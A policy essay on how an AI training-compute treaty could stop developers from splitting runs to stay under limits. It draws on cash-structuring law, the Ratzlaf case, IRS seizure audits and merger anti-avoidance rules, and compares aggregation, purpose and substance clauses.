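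Whether a bank must add up split transactions depends largely on what it knows. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation* describes a customer who gives $7,000 to each of two agents of the same money-transfer company. Neither agent knows about the other payment, but the company knows about both, so the rule's wording requires it to add them up. For casinos, according to CustomsMobile's *Aggregation*, knowledge includes whatever an employee learns from examining the casino's books and logs. A training rule would have to go further and require cloud providers to check their logs, because otherwise a provider could avoid knowing about split runs by not looking.

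Adding up transactions doesn't catch a customer who goes to a different bank or comes back the next day. Congress therefore made the splitting itself a crime in 1986. Section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code forbids structuring transactions to evade the reports. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* lists a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, such as a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

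### What a structurer has to know

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in Reno, Nevada, and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino explained that it had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque, and lent him a limousine to visit the local banks. He bought each cheque from a different bank, for less than $10,000 (*Ratzlaf v. United States*, U.S. Supreme Court, 1994).

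Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the money to avoid the reports, but said he hadn't known that splitting was illegal. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the government had to prove he did know. The penalty applied only to people "willfully violating" the law, and the majority didn't think splitting was so obviously wrong that everyone would realise it was a crime. Justice Ginsburg gave the example of a shopkeeper who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might split their deposits because they fear burglars. Justice Blackmun replied for the dissenters that anyone who splits tens of thousands of dollars to defeat a report already knows that the law regulates such transactions.

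Prosecutors then had to drop many pending cases, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, because agents generally hadn't gathered evidence of what the defendants knew about the law. Congress removed the "willfully" requirement for structuring cases in September 1994. Since then, prosecutors have only had to prove that the defendant meant to evade the report, so Ginsburg's shopkeeper would now be committing a crime.

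### Seizures from ordinary businesses

The government can also seize structured money without convicting anyone. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, examined a sample of these seizures by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from fiscal years 2012 to 2014. In 278 cases the auditors could tell where the money came from:

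- In 26 cases, the money came from crime or the owner had used it in one.
- In 21 cases, the money was legal but investigators found tax violations.
- In the other 231 cases, the auditors found no wrongdoing except the alleged structuring. The government kept $17.1 million from these owners, or about $74,000 each.

So 83% of the cases were unrelated to the crimes the reports are meant to expose. Most of the people whose money was legal ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations.

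Investigators relied mainly on the pattern of transactions. Of 235 case files, 89% listed amounts between $9,000 and $10,000. But 29% also included transactions above $10,000, which is unusual for someone trying to avoid reports. Agents usually interviewed the owners only after taking the money. In 54 of 229 interviews, the owner gave a reasonable explanation, such as an insurance policy that limited how much cash the business could hold or carry. In 43 of those cases, TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had considered the explanation.

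In 141 of the 229 interviews, owners said they knew about some kind of form and had deliberately stayed under $10,000, so not all of them were innocent under the statute. The IRS correctly replied to the auditors that the law doesn't require the money to come from crime. Congress had written a ban that covered people few voters would want to punish, and relied on officials to use it sensibly.

In October 2014 the IRS said it would stop seizing money from legal sources unless the circumstances were exceptional. Investigations with such seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015. Congress wrote a similar restriction into the Taxpayer First Act in 2019.

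### Looking through the structure of a deal

In the United States, companies planning a large merger have to notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), then wait, typically 30 days, before they complete it. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2019) put the maximum penalty at $42,530 for each day of violation. Under the FTC's *16 CFR § 801.90* (2010), officials must disregard any arrangement made to avoid these requirements and apply the law "to the substance of the transaction".

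The rule includes an example that closely resembles run-splitting. A company buys a chain of twenty hardware stores through five contracts of $12 million each, which take effect on five successive days. Each contract is below the filing threshold of about $50 million, but officials would treat the five as one $60 million purchase.

The best-known real case is Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical subsidiary in 2016. Toshiba needed the money before its financial year ended, which left too little time for an antitrust review. It sold the subsidiary's voting shares to a specially created company for $900, and sold Canon one non-voting share and a set of options for about $6 billion. Formally, neither sale needed a filing. The FTC (2019) announced that Canon and Toshiba would pay $2.5 million each, together less than 0.1% of the price.

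FTC staff explained that the test is whether the benefit of a deal's structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba may have had a legitimate reason for hurrying, but it got its money early only by delaying the review. A structure chosen to save tax would be acceptable if the saving had nothing to do with the filing.

A buyer that actually stays below the threshold breaks no rule, even if it chose the amount to avoid a review, because in substance it made a small purchase. Drafters of a training rule should copy this approach rather than the broader American ban on splitting export orders.

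The merger rule's weakness is uncertainty. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls enforcement sporadic and the line "necessarily imprecise". In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, another AI chip company, and hired many of its key staff. Neither the licence nor the hiring needed a filing. Two senators suggested that Nvidia might have broken the rule, but HSF Kramer argues that it didn't, because the deal had real economic substance and Groq remains in business.

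Officials reduce the uncertainty by answering questions in advance. FTC staff told one investor that moving shares into a trust before a deal wouldn't count as avoidance, provided the transfer was not a sham. But such advice can change: the FTC withdrew its 2003 guidance that special dividends could never be an avoidance device.

### Three clauses for a training class

Each of these methods could protect the MIRI draft's free tier of runs below 10²² FLOP. An automatic aggregation clause might read:

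> The compute of a training run includes all compute that anyone used, in the twelve months before the run ends, to train the weights it starts from or combines. Training that finished before this agreement took effect does not count.

A ban that depends on purpose might read:

> Nobody may divide training into separate runs or among separate developers to avoid a limit in this agreement. Training a smaller model to stay within a limit is not a breach.

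A general power to look at substance might read:

> The authority may treat several runs as one if they form a single training effort. It must consider whether the runs share weights, staff, money or a plan, and whether each produced something its developer would have wanted on its own.

Three hypothetical cases illustrate how these clauses would apply. A laboratory's run of 8 × 10²¹ FLOP crashes three-quarters of the way through, and the laboratory resumes it from a checkpoint. Every summer, a university uses 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to fine-tune a pre-pause open model, starting from the previous summer's version. A firm plans ten linked runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each and carries them out over three months.

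| Developer | Aggregation clause | Purpose clause | Substance clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with a crashed run | Total of 8 × 10²¹; no permission needed | No breach, though it may have to show that the run crashed | One run of 8 × 10²¹; no permission needed |
| University with yearly fine-tunes | At most 6 × 10²¹ in twelve months; no permission needed | No breach | Probably separate projects, but the authority could disagree |
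| Firm with ten planned runs | Needs permission from the second run | Breach, if the authority can prove the plan | One run of 9 × 10²²; needs permission from the start |

The aggregation clause gives the right answer each time without anyone having to determine the developer's intent. It also counts compute that "anyone" used, so passing the checkpoint to a subsidiary or contractor doesn't lower the total. A model's weights connect one run to the next, provided that developers keep records of the checkpoints. Banks can't add up cash this way because bundles of banknotes have no such link.

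The firm could still get around the aggregation clause by waiting a year between runs, although the ten runs would take nine years. It could also train a student on a larger model's answers, because the clause tracks weights, not text. The authority could use the substance clause in some of these cases, and the purpose clause if it found the firm's plan.

| | Aggregation | Purpose | Substance |
|---|---|---|---|
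| Certainty for developers | High, if they know the model's history | They know their own purpose, but not how it will look to officials | Low until the authority has decided many cases |
| What the authority has to prove | Which weights each run started from | Why the developer split the work | That the runs were one effort |
| Likely false alarms | Long projects with large totals | Runs that fall just below the limit for innocent reasons | Related projects that share staff or weights |
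| Delay | Only for projects above the limit | None beforehand, but enforcement comes after the training | Time to get a ruling in doubtful cases |

A purpose clause would probably produce false alarms, as the cash seizures did. A sensible laboratory that knows the limit is 10²² FLOP will design many runs at about 9 × 10²¹, just as Ginsburg's shopkeeper brought $9,500. If inspectors treat runs just under the limit as evidence of guilt, most of the laboratories they flag will be obeying the rule.

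Aggregation rules also cause false alarms. If inspectors approve a run of 10²³ FLOP and its developer publishes the model, everyone who fine-tunes it within a year needs permission. Drafters could fix this by excluding compute that inspectors have already approved from the total.

Enforcement after the event is too slow to prevent run-splitting. American agencies settled with Canon and Toshiba more than three years after their deal. In an older case that HSF Kramer describes, the construction company Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in 1987, just below a $15 million threshold, while a partnership it had formed bought more. The agencies did not sue until 1992. A chain of runs on 16 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, less time than the agencies took in either case.

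The best combination is therefore to make aggregation the everyday rule and keep the other two clauses in reserve. The authority could use its substance power to require permission for future runs, without punishing developers who had reasonably thought their runs were separate. It could penalize splitting only when it can prove that a developer planned it.

### How long to keep counting

Banks add up a customer's cash transactions over one day. Businesses that receive cash have to look further back, because FinCEN's *31 CFR § 1010.330* (2013) counts instalments for a single purchase together. For training, the right period for adding up runs depends on how much it slows a chain of split runs and how many innocent projects it catches. The table applies different periods to a chain of runs just below 10²² FLOP and to the university's fine-tunes.

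| Period over which linked runs add up | Time for the chain to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When the university first needs permission |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 2 years on 16 H100s; about 100 days on a larger cluster | Never |
| One month | About 8 years | Never |
| One year | About 100 years | Never |
| The model's whole life | Never, without permission | Fourth summer |

A one-year counting period looks like a good choice, since it makes the chain impractically slow without affecting the university. That delay shrinks if training methods keep improving. If they improve threefold each year, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need about 3.7 × 10²² after three years. By then the chain could have used four yearly allowances, or 4 × 10²² FLOP. But a single exempt run would be enough after 4.2 years, so counting compute over the model's whole life would gain the coalition little more than a year.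 To gain more time, it would have to lower the limit or slow the improvement in methods.

The period should also roll forward from each run instead of restarting every January. The U.S. Supreme Court mentioned taxpayers who legally gave away $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day to stay within a yearly limit on gifts. A developer could do the same with one training run in December and another in January.

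### A safety margin and advance notice

No rule will catch every chain, so drafters should set the limit low enough that a few missed runs don't matter. Scher and colleagues put their ban below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, partly as a buffer against better algorithms. The free tier ends at a hundredth of the ban's threshold. If inspectors missed all ten of the firm's runs, the resulting model would have taken 9 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of that threshold.

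The size of the margin can depend on how well inspectors detect chains:

highest safe limit = dangerous amount of compute ÷ longest chain that inspectors might miss

If 10²⁴ FLOP were the dangerous amount and inspectors could reliably catch any chain of more than 20 runs, the limit could be 5 × 10²² FLOP per run, five times what the present draft allows. If inspectors might miss a chain of 1,000 runs, the limit would have to fall to 10²¹ FLOP. Good checkpoint records are a nuisance to keep, but they benefit ordinary researchers because they help inspectors catch shorter chains, which allows a higher limit.

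Advance notice would help inspectors spot a chain of runs while it is still short. Developers could send a brief notice stating the starting checkpoint and expected compute when a model's total for the past year was about to pass 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, half the limit. This threshold has to apply to the total, because a developer could avoid a per-run threshold by using two hundred smaller runs instead of a hundred.

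It is harder to decide whether the developer should also have to wait after giving notice. A 30-day wait before each run, as in merger law, would stretch a chain of a hundred runs on 16 H100s from two years to about ten, but a student would also have to wait a month to start a week-long job. For runs inside the free tier, notice without a waiting period seems enough, because an inspector who sees something odd can still stop the run. A restart after a crash shouldn't need a new notice.

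### Who has to prove what

Putting the burden of proof on the authority doesn't protect people much if it can act first and they can't afford to fight. In the cash cases, the government formally had to show that structuring was more likely than not before it could keep the money. But a judge could authorise the seizure on probable cause, a lower standard, usually before anyone had asked the owner for an explanation. Of the 252 owners with legal money, only one took the case to judgment, and she won because the government had missed a deadline. The rest settled, gave up or got their money back in some other way.

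A training rule could divide the burden of proof according to who has the evidence. The developer has the checkpoints and logs, so it should have to show where a run started. If it can't, the authority could count the run together with the developer's other recent runs. The authority should have to prove that the developer planned to evade the limit before imposing a penalty, because an honest developer can't easily prove that it had no such plan.

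Inspectors would also need to act on suspicion. This does less harm in training than in banking, because a laboratory can save a checkpoint and resume later, while a restaurant that loses its bank balance may not be able to pay its staff. If a halt could last up to two weeks, with a hearing before any extension, an innocent laboratory would lose time and perhaps some rented chips.

### How wide should the count be?

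The aggregation clause above adds up only the training in one model's line of descent. A wider rule could add up everything a developer and its affiliates train, including experiments and separate models. Unlike the narrower clause, it would cover a developer who uses a hundred small experiments to perfect a method for a later run.

The case for a wide count is that some mistakes may be impossible to correct. Scher and colleagues write that the creation of superintelligence by anyone, anywhere, "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They contrast this with the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which most people consider a success even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired them. On this view, catching one dangerous run justifies making a thousand researchers fill in unnecessary forms. They also prefer numerical caps in treaties because caps prevent arguments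 over the meaning of vaguer terms. A purpose clause would be especially weak between governments, since neither the United States nor China could easily prove why the other had split a project.

The argument against a wide count is that it would burden small companies, universities and individual researchers. Compute thresholds are supposed to spare them, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Suppose a university has 50 research groups that each use 10²¹ FLOP a year on unrelated models. No model comes near the limit, but the university's total is five times the limit. Under the wide rule, the groups would soon have to ask permission for ordinary experiments. A large AI company has a compliance department to handle such requests, but a doctoral student would probably choose a different topic to avoid making one.

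Vague rules could favour large firms in a similar way. A company that can pay lawyers to argue about the substance of its runs will take more risks than a laboratory that can't. Precise rules don't remove this advantage, because a company with good advisers can use their exceptions. Nvidia's $20 billion deal with Groq, for example, needed no merger filing because the FTC's staff had long treated non-exclusive licences as outside the rules.

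If missing a single run could cause irreversible harm, the argument for caution is strong, but it supports a lower limit and better chip counts more than a wide or vague rule. A developer willing to hide a dangerous run wouldn't be deterred by a rule that counts its other experiments too, because it wouldn't report those either. The wide count would mainly catch large companies that obey the law and run many experiments. Drafters could cover those companies by applying the wide count only to developers that spend more than a set amount on AI research, which would exempt the university's 50 groups.
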